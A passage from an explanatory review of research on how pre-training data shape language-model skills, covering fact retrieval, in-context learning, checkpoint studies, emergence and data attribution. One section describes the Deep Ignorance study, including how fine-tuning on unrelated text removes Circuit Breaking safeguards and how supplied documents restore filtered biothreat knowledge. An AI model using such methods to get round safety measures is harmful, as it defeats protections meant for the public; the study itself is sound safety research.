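The spacing experiment is the strongest evidence for overwriting, because it changes only the opportunity to forget. Huang and colleagues call their language-model results supporting evidence and do not claim a complete account. Larger networks can also represent more, and they learn more from each example. The Decoder's news report on the work, *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss*, mentions another explanation from a team at MIT, that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap. None of the models had more than about 4 billion weights, and unlike many commercial models, none trained on far more text than is usual for its size.

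Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer who needs a small model to have a rare skill may do better to add more examples of it to the training data than to pay for a larger model, though they did not compare the costs. They also note that later training can teach a small model tasks that it missed in pre-training, so a skill's absence from a small base model is weak evidence of how hard it would be to add.

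### Facts that a model has read but cannot retrieve

Other properties of the data matter besides frequency. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*, an earlier part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pre-trained a model on short biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about some of those people. They tested it on questions about the rest, whose biographies were in the pre-training data but who did not appear in the fine-tuning questions.

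The model answered 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly when the pre-training text contained one biography of each person, and more than 96.6 per cent when it contained five, worded differently and with the sentences in varying order. The fine-tuning was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the variety of the pre-training text.

A likely reason is that next-token prediction does not require a model to connect a fact with a name. Suppose the only biography of a woman gives her birthplace, university and employer, in that order. The model can predict the employer from the sentence about the university. A question that supplies only her name then lacks the cue the model learned to use. If there are several biographies of her and their order and wording vary, her name is the only cue that is always present.

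Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the questions about some of the people into pre-training from the start. The model then answered over 85 per cent of the questions about the other people correctly, even with only one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this method to studying to pass a test and consider it less practical than varying the text, although developers now do something similar when they add question-and-answer data in mid-training.

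For a developer, this means that a model may be unable to answer a question about a fact even if the fact was in its training data. Model makers have begun to act on this finding. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus includes web text that a language model has rewritten, and Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's report that models with 8 billion weights scored 3 and 7 points higher on average when trained on it than when trained on two other well-known corpora. This comparison isolates the effect of rewriting less well than the one with biographies, because the corpora also differ in how they were filtered.

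According to Allen-Zhu's account of the 2023 experiments, models that could flexibly retrieve stored facts also performed poorly on the simplest operations, such as classifying or comparing those facts. A model might correctly output two people's birth years, for instance, but fail to identify who is older. Writing the facts out first solved much of the problem, because the model could then use the written text.

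In another part of the series, Allen-Zhu reports that a model pre-trained only on error-free solutions to mathematics problems did not learn to notice and correct its own mistakes. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, did not teach the model to do this. Fine-tuning all the weights also failed unless it lasted about as long as pre-training had. Allen-Zhu concludes that a base model should already have the basic skills that post-training will build on.

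This finding is hard to reconcile fully with the view that later training can supply what a small model missed. Whether it can may depend on the skill. A model can learn a new rule for choosing one token without changing much else, but correcting errors affects how it works through a whole solution. The experiment also used fine-tuning on examples, so controlled studies that end in reinforcement learning are a better guide to what reinforcement learning can add.

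### Which data produce in-context learning

Controlled data can also help explain in-context learning. Xie and colleagues had linked this ability to training on documents that each have one underlying concept. Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for simpler statistical causes in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022).

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and a final character for the network to label. The network can either store the label of every character in its weights or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label. Only the second method works for characters that never appeared in training, so tests with new characters show which method the network has learned.

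The networks learned the copying method when the data were "bursty", meaning that a character that occurred once in a sequence was likely to occur there again. The data also had to contain many different characters, most of them rare. With few characters and no burstiness, the networks stored the labels in their weights. They could learn both methods when a few characters were very common and many were rare, as with words in a language.

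Ordinary text has these properties. Most surnames are absent from most documents, but a surname that appears in a news story will probably appear in it several times. A model can rarely predict such a name from the knowledge in its weights, but it can easily predict a repeat from the earlier part of the story. Training on such text therefore rewards a general tendency to use earlier context, though nobody designed the text for that purpose.

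Singh, Chan and colleagues found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) that in-context learning could appear in similar small experiments and then fade with further training, as the network came to rely on labels stored in its weights. Huang and colleagues mention this line of work as a sign that models might move from a general rule towards memorisation on very frequent tasks, the opposite of how they develop on rare ones. All of this evidence comes from toy problems. A large language model is trained on far more variety than it can memorise, so copying from the context should stay useful for much longer.

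### Learning logic before language

If pre-training teaches general methods such as looking back, a model might learn some of them from data without language. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) tested this by training a model on formal logical derivations before training it on English.

The researchers collected 247 rule patterns from three kinds of logic and used them to generate derivations automatically. In each training example, the model received the premises, the target conclusion and the steps so far, and had to produce the next step. For instance, it should derive "Q" from "P → Q" and "P". They also renamed the symbols at random so that the model could not rely on particular letters.

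After about 2.5 billion tokens of this, the researchers replaced the parts of the network that represent individual symbols with untrained ones for English tokens. They kept the layers in between and trained the whole model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The model had no English content to remember, so anything that carried over had to be in how those layers process a sequence. For comparison, the researchers trained one model with no preparation, one that had started with nested brackets and one that had started with simple algorithms such as sorting. Each model had 254 million weights.

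| First stage | Final perplexity on web text | Mean accuracy on 17 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Nested brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The tasks covered string operations, word forms, reading comprehension and combinations of skills. The model that began with logic reached an average of 80 per cent with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the unprepared model. All four models did about equally well on a separate grammar test and stopped improving on it early. The model that began with logic and the one that began with brackets ended with the same perplexity, but their scores on the tasks differed by seven points. Liu and colleagues had similarly found that models with the same pre-training loss can differ in usefulness.

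Cheng and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on the kind of structure, because sorting and set operations did not help on the tasks. The logic model used fewer directions in its internal representations than the others, and it lost less accuracy when the researchers removed weights. With 40 per cent of the weights removed, it lost 14.4 per cent of its original accuracy, while the unprepared model lost 24.7 per cent.

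The seven-point gain may be overstated. The researchers completed only one full run per condition, so some of the gain could be luck. They also kept only tasks on which at least one of the three prepared models reached 80 per cent accuracy. The unprepared model's results did not affect that choice, so it may look worse than it would on a full set of tasks. The researchers did not test the models after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a developer who adapts such a model would notice any benefit.

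### Removing a subject from the corpus

The opposite experiment is to remove material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology, knowledge that could be used for both medicine and weapons, to make open-weight models safer. Anyone can download such a model and fine-tune it, and fine-tuning easily undoes the safeguards that developers add after pre-training.

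A team from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in a mid-training stage. The team used a language model to help compile a list of suspicious terms from relevant papers. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42 per cent in pre-training and 9.36 per cent in mid-training. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged mid-training documents and removed 4.96 per cent of them. For the filtered models, the team repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

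O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. The unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. But they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so they prepared two harder versions. In the first, they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, they presented each option to the model separately and compared the probabilities it gave them.

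On the first test, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above models protected by Circuit Breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. On the second, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests of 53 academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

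O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology papers over 10,000 steps. They report that the models resisted throughout and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training safeguards. Earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Still, 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the amount used in pre-training, so much longer fine-tuning might restore the knowledge.

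Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly disabled Circuit Breaking, and the models again answered questions about biological threats. The articles were unrelated to that subject, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles had no effect on their scores. Comparing the two results distinguishes suppressed knowledge from knowledge that was never learned, which is very hard to do with a finished commercial product.

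Filtering removed facts from the models but not the ability to use those facts when they were supplied. The filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included the summary of a paper that contained the answer. Adding Circuit Breaking made it harder for them to use supplied text, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore regain much of the removed information.

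The experiment shows that the removed documents together supplied most of the knowledge that the test measures, but it does not identify which ones mattered. The filters were set to remove too much rather than too little, so they also removed harmless biology. Facts are also relatively easy to filter out, because they occur in documents that contain recognisable terms. The examples from which a model learns to reason, or those that shape its conduct, would be much harder for a filter to recognise.

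### Do results from small models hold for larger ones?

Researchers can seldom afford to repeat a small experiment at full scale, but Allen-Zhu did so for some predictions about architecture. Experiments on synthetic tasks, using models with fewer than 100 million weights, had suggested that transformers learn better with an added component called a Canon layer, which mixes each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. In a first trial with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, the benefit was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

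Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with up to 8 billion weights on one or two trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC. This time, transformers with Canon layers did better in all four settings, by 0.8 to 1.5 points on an average of 13 benchmarks. Results on the synthetic tasks had pointed to this improvement, while a trial on real text that used far more compute had not detected it. This supports using small synthetic experiments, although the prediction concerned architecture rather than data and the same researcher designed both the small and large tests.

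In the same models, some basic skills developed little from ordinary text. Allen-Zhu tested the models before any post-training. In the easier test, a model had to find one person's birth year in a prompt that gave five people's birth years. All the models could do this when the prompt contained nothing else. With 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the transformers still answered at least 99.5 per cent of questions correctly. Models with a linear architecture, which keep only a memory of fixed size, fell to between 72 and 98 per cent. Yet these models had matched or beaten ordinary transformers on most of the standard benchmark averages. So the architecture also affects what a model learns from a given corpus.

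In the harder test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people and states that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model must give the birth year of one of the second three, so it first has to identify who shares that person's birth year. Guessing among the three years would succeed a third of the time, and almost every model scored within five percentage points of that. The transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50 per cent, but most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Yet these transformers scored above 60 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

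Small transformers can learn to follow such links almost perfectly when their synthetic training data include examples throughout. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pre-training, well before the first trillion tokens, instead of in later stages. The advice is plausible, but the 64 runs did not test it, because they all used the same collection of text. Testing it at this scale would take at least two more runs, identical except for the presence of the examples.

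The failure is also weak evidence about what current commercial models can do. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on more than five times as much text as most of Allen-Zhu's models, with written-out reasoning added in mid-training. Outside researchers cannot retrain frontier models with one part of the training changed, so they have to judge from smaller experiments whether ordinary text, added reasoning data or later training produced a given skill.

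## Records of training runs: when skills appear

Retraining a model on altered data is expensive, but researchers can instead study checkpoints that a developer saved during an ordinary run. They give every checkpoint the same test to see when the model starts to pass it. If that happens during pre-training, the later stages cannot have created the skill. Researchers can also start reinforcement learning from different checkpoints, or track a habit such as flattery across checkpoints.

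Many of these studies use Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI published in 2023. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 updates, and one every 1,000 updates until training ends at update 143,000. Each update uses about 2.1 million tokens, for a total of about 300 billion. Five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, have ten runs each, with the same recipe but different random seeds. A seed is a number that the training program uses to generate its random choices, most importantly the starting weights. It often sets the order of the data too, so comparing seeds shows how much chance matters but may not show which random choice made the difference. The OLMo family, which includes Olmo 3, has checkpoints of larger models trained on trillions of tokens, but generally only one run of each.

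### Induction heads

The best-studied skill in these records is copying from earlier text, a simple form of in-context learning. It depends on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns that token and the earlier ones weights that sum to 1, then adds the weighted average of their information to the token's representation. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

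Two heads in different layers can together continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose the text so far is "K R T M K R":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | K | R | T | M | K | R |
| Preceding token, as recorded by the first head | – | K | R | T | M | K |

At each position, the first head attends to the previous token and records it. The second, called the induction head, attends to an earlier position where the recorded token matches the current one. At position 6 the current token is R, so the head attends to position 3, where the recorded token is also R. The token at position 3 is T, so the head raises the probability of T as the next token. This mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers test for it with random sequences that the model cannot have memorised.

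Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, gave such sequences to five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights and measured how much repetition lowered the loss. The reduction was 0.022 nats after 1.07 billion tokens of training and 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens. A reduction of 9.7 nats is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct token by about 16,000. Between these checkpoints, the best induction head's share of attention on the right position rose from 0.019 to 0.93. The previous-token head had already reached 0.37 by the earlier checkpoint, about ten times its baseline.

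All five models made this jump between the same two checkpoints, within the first 1 per cent of training. They also shared a batch size and a context length. Howe cites earlier work by Aoyama and Wilcox that uses these two settings, along with statistics on neighbouring tokens, to predict when induction heads form. Two generations of OLMo models showed the same sequence. In OLMo 2, for example, the previous-token head had formed by 1 billion tokens, but the model could not yet copy. It could copy by the next available checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, so the jump may have come at any point in between.

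A skill can also fade. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters partly lost its induction head later in training, with the attention score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

### The same recipe, different skills

Induction appeared at about the same point in training in all five Pythia models, but the timing of other skills varies much more, even between runs of the same size. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the fifty small Pythia runs on four tasks, each a single prompt with one correct next token. The copying prompt is a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number. In another prompt, one of two named people gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. A run counted as having a skill if the model ranked the correct token as most likely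 at the end of training. The researchers then searched back for the first checkpoint at which this was true.

All ten runs with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned the copying prompt. At smaller sizes, only some runs did. Successful runs learned it at very different points in training, and larger models tended to learn it earlier.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues had reported a similar split in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026). According to Baherwani and colleagues, the paper found that on many tasks, models of the same size either solved the task reliably or failed completely, depending on the random seed, and that the share of successful runs grew with size. Averaging over seeds hides this split. If four runs in ten always solve a task and six never do, the average score is 40 per cent, although every run scores either 0 or 100 per cent.

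The improvement within a run was abrupt too. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), the same researchers' plain-language account, describes a training run of a model with 410 million weights. The probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 between two checkpoints. Researchers dispute whether all-or-nothing scoring causes sudden gains across model sizes, but it can't explain this jump, because probability is continuous. However, the checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so the rise may have been gradual between them.

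To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint before the jump with the first one after it. They ran the prompt through the earlier model, replacing one head's attention pattern with the one from the later model and changing nothing else. They did this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the change raised the probability of the correct token. For the copying prompt, the highest-ranked heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the number to be copied. Transferring those two patterns recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model could already use the information from those tokens once its heads attended to them.

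This method dates a skill from a single prompt, but different prompts for the same task produced jumps at different times. The researchers used seven runs of the largest model to check whether the same heads were responsible across prompts. The sets of 16 top-ranked heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The prompts therefore rely on some of the same heads, and the researchers speculate that a model learns separately when to use them. That may be why a Pythia model can have induction heads after 1 per cent of training and still fail a particular copying prompt for much longer.

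### Why finding the right pattern may take luck

Researchers can't adjust how hard an attention pattern is to find in ordinary text, which is why the plain-language account calls the Pythia results "purely observational." Baherwani and colleagues therefore built an artificial task. The model reads 16 random bits and has to output 16 more, each of which depends on whether the sum of certain input bits is odd or even. The model is not told which input bits matter for which output bit.

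If each output bit depends on three input bits, there are 560 possible combinations. In this version, the loss of a one-layer transformer stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever the model found the right combination for another output bit. If each output bit depends on eight input bits, there are 12,870 combinations, and the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. But it learned this harder version in under 1,000 steps when the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits, so almost all of the difficulty was in finding those bits.

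Models with more heads did better, and the researchers suggest that each head searches separately. If, for illustration, each head had an independent 2 per cent chance of finding a pattern during training, a model with 20 heads would find it in about a third of runs and a model with 200 heads in about 98 per cent. Separate searches would explain why skills appear earlier and more reliably in larger models. The overwriting that Huang and colleagues described could also contribute.

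The artificial task is simpler than language in one important way, since the relevant bits are always in the same positions, while an induction head has to find a position that changes with every text. The Pythia evidence covers only elementary skills in models with at most 410 million weights.

The training data can also affect when a skill appears. In a trial using models with 160 million weights and four random seeds, models learned to repeat a phrase sooner when their training began with nested brackets or patterns from simple grid-like simulations than when it began with English. They did not consistently learn to continue a numbered list sooner.

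Two small models trained with the same recipe can reach a similar loss, yet only one may have the skill a developer needs. The size of this risk is mostly unknown for large models, because few organisations can afford to repeat a full training run just to compare results.

### A stable order across models

Other researchers emphasise how regular pre-training is. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose the implicit curriculum hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models acquire skills in a similar order even when their training data differ, and they learn the components of a skill before the skill itself.

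The researchers wrote 91 short tasks, which the models had to work out from examples in the prompt. The 53 simple ones include copying a string, putting a noun in the plural, translating a word, naming a country's capital and doing arithmetic. The other 38 combine such steps. One asks for the "-ing" form of a verb in capitals, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". The models came from the Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360 families and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, none from after the first trillion tokens of training, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed 80 per cent.

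For every pair of models, they then calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both models learned the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over the 45 pairs it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying and simple pronoun questions first, then changes of case, word forms and translation, with multi-step arithmetic and most combined tasks near the end. Differences in data did not always affect the order more than differences in size. The correlation was 0.90 between the largest Pythia model and Amber, an LLM360 model trained on another corpus, but 0.72 between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion weights, which shared a corpus.

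The agreement depends on how the researchers define learning. When they used half of each model's best score as the threshold, the average correlation fell to about 0.53, and for one pair it was below 0.1. Liu, Sun and colleagues argue that a weak model can reach half of a very low maximum early on without being able to do the task. This is a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold. But with a fixed threshold, tasks a model never learns all tie for last place, so some of the agreement may reflect which tasks were too hard for all the models. Combinations that involve spelling a word backwards, for example, usually stayed at zero throughout.

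The claim that combined tasks appear no earlier than their components has more exceptions than the summary of the work suggests. It held in 54 of 76 comparisons. In 19, the combined task appeared before one of its components, and in three it appeared before both. Those three all involved naming the first letter of a word. Translating a word and giving the first letter of the result may be easier for a model than the task the researchers regarded as simpler.

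Skills can appear in the same order across training runs even if their timing is random. Suppose that in one run a model learns to copy after 2 billion tokens, to form plurals after 20 billion and to translate after 100 billion, while in another it needs 4, 50 and 180 billion. The rank correlation between the runs is 1, although the second needs about twice as many tokens for each skill. Chance is more likely to change the order of two skills that normally appear close together, and it may prevent a small model from learning one of them.

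So the two findings are compatible, but nobody has yet tested them properly together. Liu, Sun and colleagues used one run of each model, so their correlations cannot separate the effect of chance from the effects of size and data. A direct test would give all 91 tasks to many runs of the same model. The ten runs of the Pythia model with 410 million weights would allow this at the bottom of the size range, since the researchers excluded smaller models for doing too badly.

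Work by Chang and colleagues, which Trott describes in *How a model got its weights*, gives further evidence of regularity at a more basic level. It compared small transformers with simple counting models. Early in training, the transformers' predictions were closest to the frequencies of individual tokens, then to statistics for sequences of two tokens, then three, four and five.

A skill may appear late in training because examples of it are rare, because it requires another skill first, or because the attention pattern it needs is hard to find. Even when skills appear in a regular order, the order doesn't explain why one comes late. Researchers who don't control the training data know when a skill appeared but have to guess why.

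The same caution applies when an internal change coincides with a new skill. Trott and a colleague studied how Pythia models distinguish senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, some heads began to attend to the adjective just as the model began to separate the senses. To check whether those heads contributed, the researchers disabled them at each checkpoint. This had no effect before the skill appeared. Afterwards, it reduced performance but did not remove the skill, particularly in larger models, where other heads could do similar work.

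### Uneven gains late in a run

The tasks above are simple enough for small models to learn early, but developers also need to know whether trillions of additional tokens still bring improvement. The ZGCM Team (2026), in *ZGCM-1*, tested 54 checkpoints of an open model with 7.4 billion weights, from 0.04 to 4.19 trillion tokens of general pre-training. None of the checkpoints had any post-training. Each figure below is an average over five neighbouring checkpoints:

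| Test | Near the start | Around 1 trillion tokens | Around 2.5 trillion | Near the end | Gain after 2.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 26.4% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 59.5% | 2.6 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.5% | 38.6% | 57.1% | 59.1% | 2.0 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13.7% | 28.3% | 36.5% | 43.5% | 7.1 points |
| GSM-Symbolic (altered school problems) | 1.2% | 25.6% | 49.2% | 64.0% | 14.8 points |

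By 2.5 trillion tokens, the model had made 92 per cent of its total improvement on MMLU, a knowledge test, but only about 76 per cent on HumanEval, a programming test. A developer who tracked only MMLU might have concluded that further pre-training was hardly worthwhile, even though the model's programming was still improving steadily.

The largest late gain, on GSM-Symbolic, is also the least certain. The team used only 50 problems, so each is worth two points and the gain amounts to about seven problems. Averaging five checkpoints smooths fluctuations between them, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of problems. Scores on the closely related GSM8K rose by only two points over the same period.

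The training data also changed during the run. For roughly the first trillion tokens, the team ordered general text from simple to complex vocabulary. It then dropped this ordering, increased the shares of code and mathematics, and added specialised reasoning data. The last two columns of scores both come from after this change, so the change alone cannot explain the difference between them, but the new mixture would have favoured programming and mathematics throughout that period. A second run with the original mixture could show how much of the late improvement came from the new data. Without one, the team treats its curves as "descriptive diagnostics", and a single run can support little more than that.

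### Forecasting a skill from an earlier internal signal

If some internal changes reliably come before a skill, developers might be able to predict the skill. Liu, Sun and colleagues took a step in this direction by extracting a list of numbers from inside the model for each task. They left out one combined task at a time and predicted its learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar numbers. The predictions explained between 68 and 84 per cent of the variation in most of the models. But they extracted the numbers using prompts that the model answered correctly, so the method reconstructs the learning curve of a skill the model already has.

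Howe tried to forecast induction, using the previous-token head as a warning. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart at the crucial point in training to test this, so Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which sequences often recur, changing only the seed. Howe counted the warning as given when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10, and the skill as present when repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 nats at two measurements in a row.

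The models learned to copy after between 5,650 and 7,400 steps, and the warning came a median of 975 steps earlier. Models with earlier warnings also tended to learn earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A warning based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but came only 50 steps ahead, when the jump was already under way. Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval about 300 steps wide, which correctly predicted when each of the other 15 would learn to copy. This is a modest improvement on ignoring the signal, since all the runs learned to copy within a range of 1,750 steps.

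Howe also looked for cases where the method would fail. In ten runs, the language made the previous token useful for ordinary prediction but gave the model no opportunity to learn induction. All ten runs produced a false warning. Adding the requirement that the model's behaviour show an early sign of copying eliminated these false alarms, and the combined signal still gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice in the runs where the model learned induction.

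The fixed delay of 975 steps failed too, because halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap. Across 80 runs, a proportional rule fitted better:

step at which the skill appears ≈ 1.19 × step at which the warning comes

After a warning at step 5,000, the skill would therefore be expected to appear at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe set this range before testing it on five new runs with a different learning rate, and the skill appeared within the range in all five.

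The result is more credible because Howe looked for flaws in the method, reported its failures, and fixed the forecasts before the new runs. Still, it is the work of a single author using very small models, and the record of those forecasts is in Howe's own code repository. It also concerns only one skill, whose mechanism researchers already understood. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for most of the abilities that developers care about, such as finding a bug in unfamiliar code. Howe also notes that a company building frontier models trains each one only once and has no matching runs in which the skill could not develop, so it cannot measure how often a warning would be false.

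A model's maker could at least record such signals during its own training runs. Closed models come without public checkpoints or access to their internal activity, so developers who build on them cannot look for precursors or find out when in training a skill appeared.

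## Tracing model outputs back to training documents

Checkpoints show when a model learned to do something, but not which text it learned from. If a model correctly gives the slope of a line through two points, it may be applying a general method or repeating a worked solution from its training data. A developer needs to know which, because only a general method is likely to work on new numbers.

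Researchers look for the source of a model's answer in two ways. One is to search the training corpus for matching text, or count how often the question's terms occur there. The other is to use influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if one document had been given slightly more weight in training.

### Finding the same words in the corpus

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights phrases in a model's reply that also appear word for word in its training data. For the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents from every stage of training.

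A search takes only about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted all the positions in the corpus by the text that follows them, as a dictionary sorts words. For every token in the reply, the program looks up where the text starting at that token would fall in this order. One of the two neighbouring entries must contain the longest match. The program discards any match that lies inside a longer one, then keeps those whose tokens are least likely to occur together by chance, about 23 for a typical reply of 458 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match and ranks them by how closely their words match the whole conversation.

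In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool returned web documents containing those words and linked to the original pages so that the user could check the claim. In a story in the style of Tolkien, it matched "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. In a correct answer to a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it matched one step word for word to the post-training data. That step calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may therefore have learned the step after pre-training, but the step is routine, and the match does not explain how the model solved the rest of the problem.

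Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. A model can learn a phrase from other copies of it, or learn a method from a document whose words it never repeats. Small changes, such as renaming the variables in a piece of code, also hide the source because every new name interrupts the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at finding the source of snippets longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables.

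*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgements by the same OLMo 2 model and found little copying. About 86 per cent of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and 1 per cent in its decisions. Decisions are usually far shorter than the reasoning before them, so their share would be low even if copying were equally common throughout.

### Counting numbers and names

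Researchers can test whether a model has learned a general method by counting terms in its training data, without finding a source for any particular answer. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, was better at arithmetic with common numbers. Its training corpus is public, so they could count how often each number appeared in it. They asked the model questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", with first numbers below 100 and second numbers up to 50. They then compared its accuracy on the most frequent and least frequent tenths of the first numbers.

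With two worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 35.9 per cent of the multiplication questions correctly. The gap in accuracy between the two groups was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2 per cent and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times in the corpus.

Some of the gap probably also arises because common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. This explains less of the difference between 23 and 24, which are close in size but differed by more than 20 points in the model's accuracy. When converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, the model was almost always right with eight examples, whether the number was common or rare. GPT-J therefore seems to have had a general rule for this conversion but only patchy knowledge of multiplication.

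In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer. They found that models of up to 176 billion weights answered more accurately when there were more of these documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about those facts well. Letting a model look up documents made its accuracy depend less on the counts.

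These counts are rough. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact as present whenever both names occur in the same sentence, which would include "She left Warsaw to tour the rest of Poland". The evidence based on such counts is also mostly correlational, although Kandpal and colleagues report a causal effect too, as do researchers who deliberately set a task's frequency in experiments.

A retraining experiment suggests that sentences naming both entities in a fact supply only part of what a model uses to learn it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts for which at least ten sentences named both entities. The model learned about 660 of them. The researchers then removed all sentences that named both entities of a learned fact, along with sentences that named just one if that name was fairly rare.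 A new model trained on the remaining text failed on 261 of the learned facts but got about 400 right. The filter may have missed some mentions, and a model can infer some answers from related facts or guess answers that are common in general.

Early in training, a model can use frequency in place of knowledge. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examined a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model during its first 1,000 updates. When the model compared two countries by area, or two universities by endowment, its choices depended mainly on how often each name occurred in the training data. This shortcut can produce reasonably accurate answers because writers tend to mention large countries more often.

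Document counts still matter in newer models, though the evidence is less direct. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) studied the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, comparing document counts with how well a simple linear formula could extract a relation, such as a country's capital, from the model's internal activity. The correlation was 0.46 for documents that mention both entities and 0.57 for documents that mention the answer. These results concern how the model stores a relation, which may differ from how accurately it answers questions.

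Reasoning before answering can also help a model recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about factual questions, it mostly listed possible answers and recalled related facts, and rarely worked through several steps of logic. Giving the model those facts also helped when its reasoning was switched off. A wrong answer about a rare subject may therefore be a failure to retrieve the fact, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies.

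### When the right answer is unlikely text

A model trained to predict text might favour likely wording even when a question has only one correct answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. One of their eleven tasks was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. When it reversed a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent. Within each task, the procedure is the same for likely and unlikely answers, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one between common and rare numbers.

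The frequency of the task mattered too. On the internet, ciphers that shift letters by 13 places are over 100 times more common than ciphers that shift them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but it decoded the 12-place version of the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

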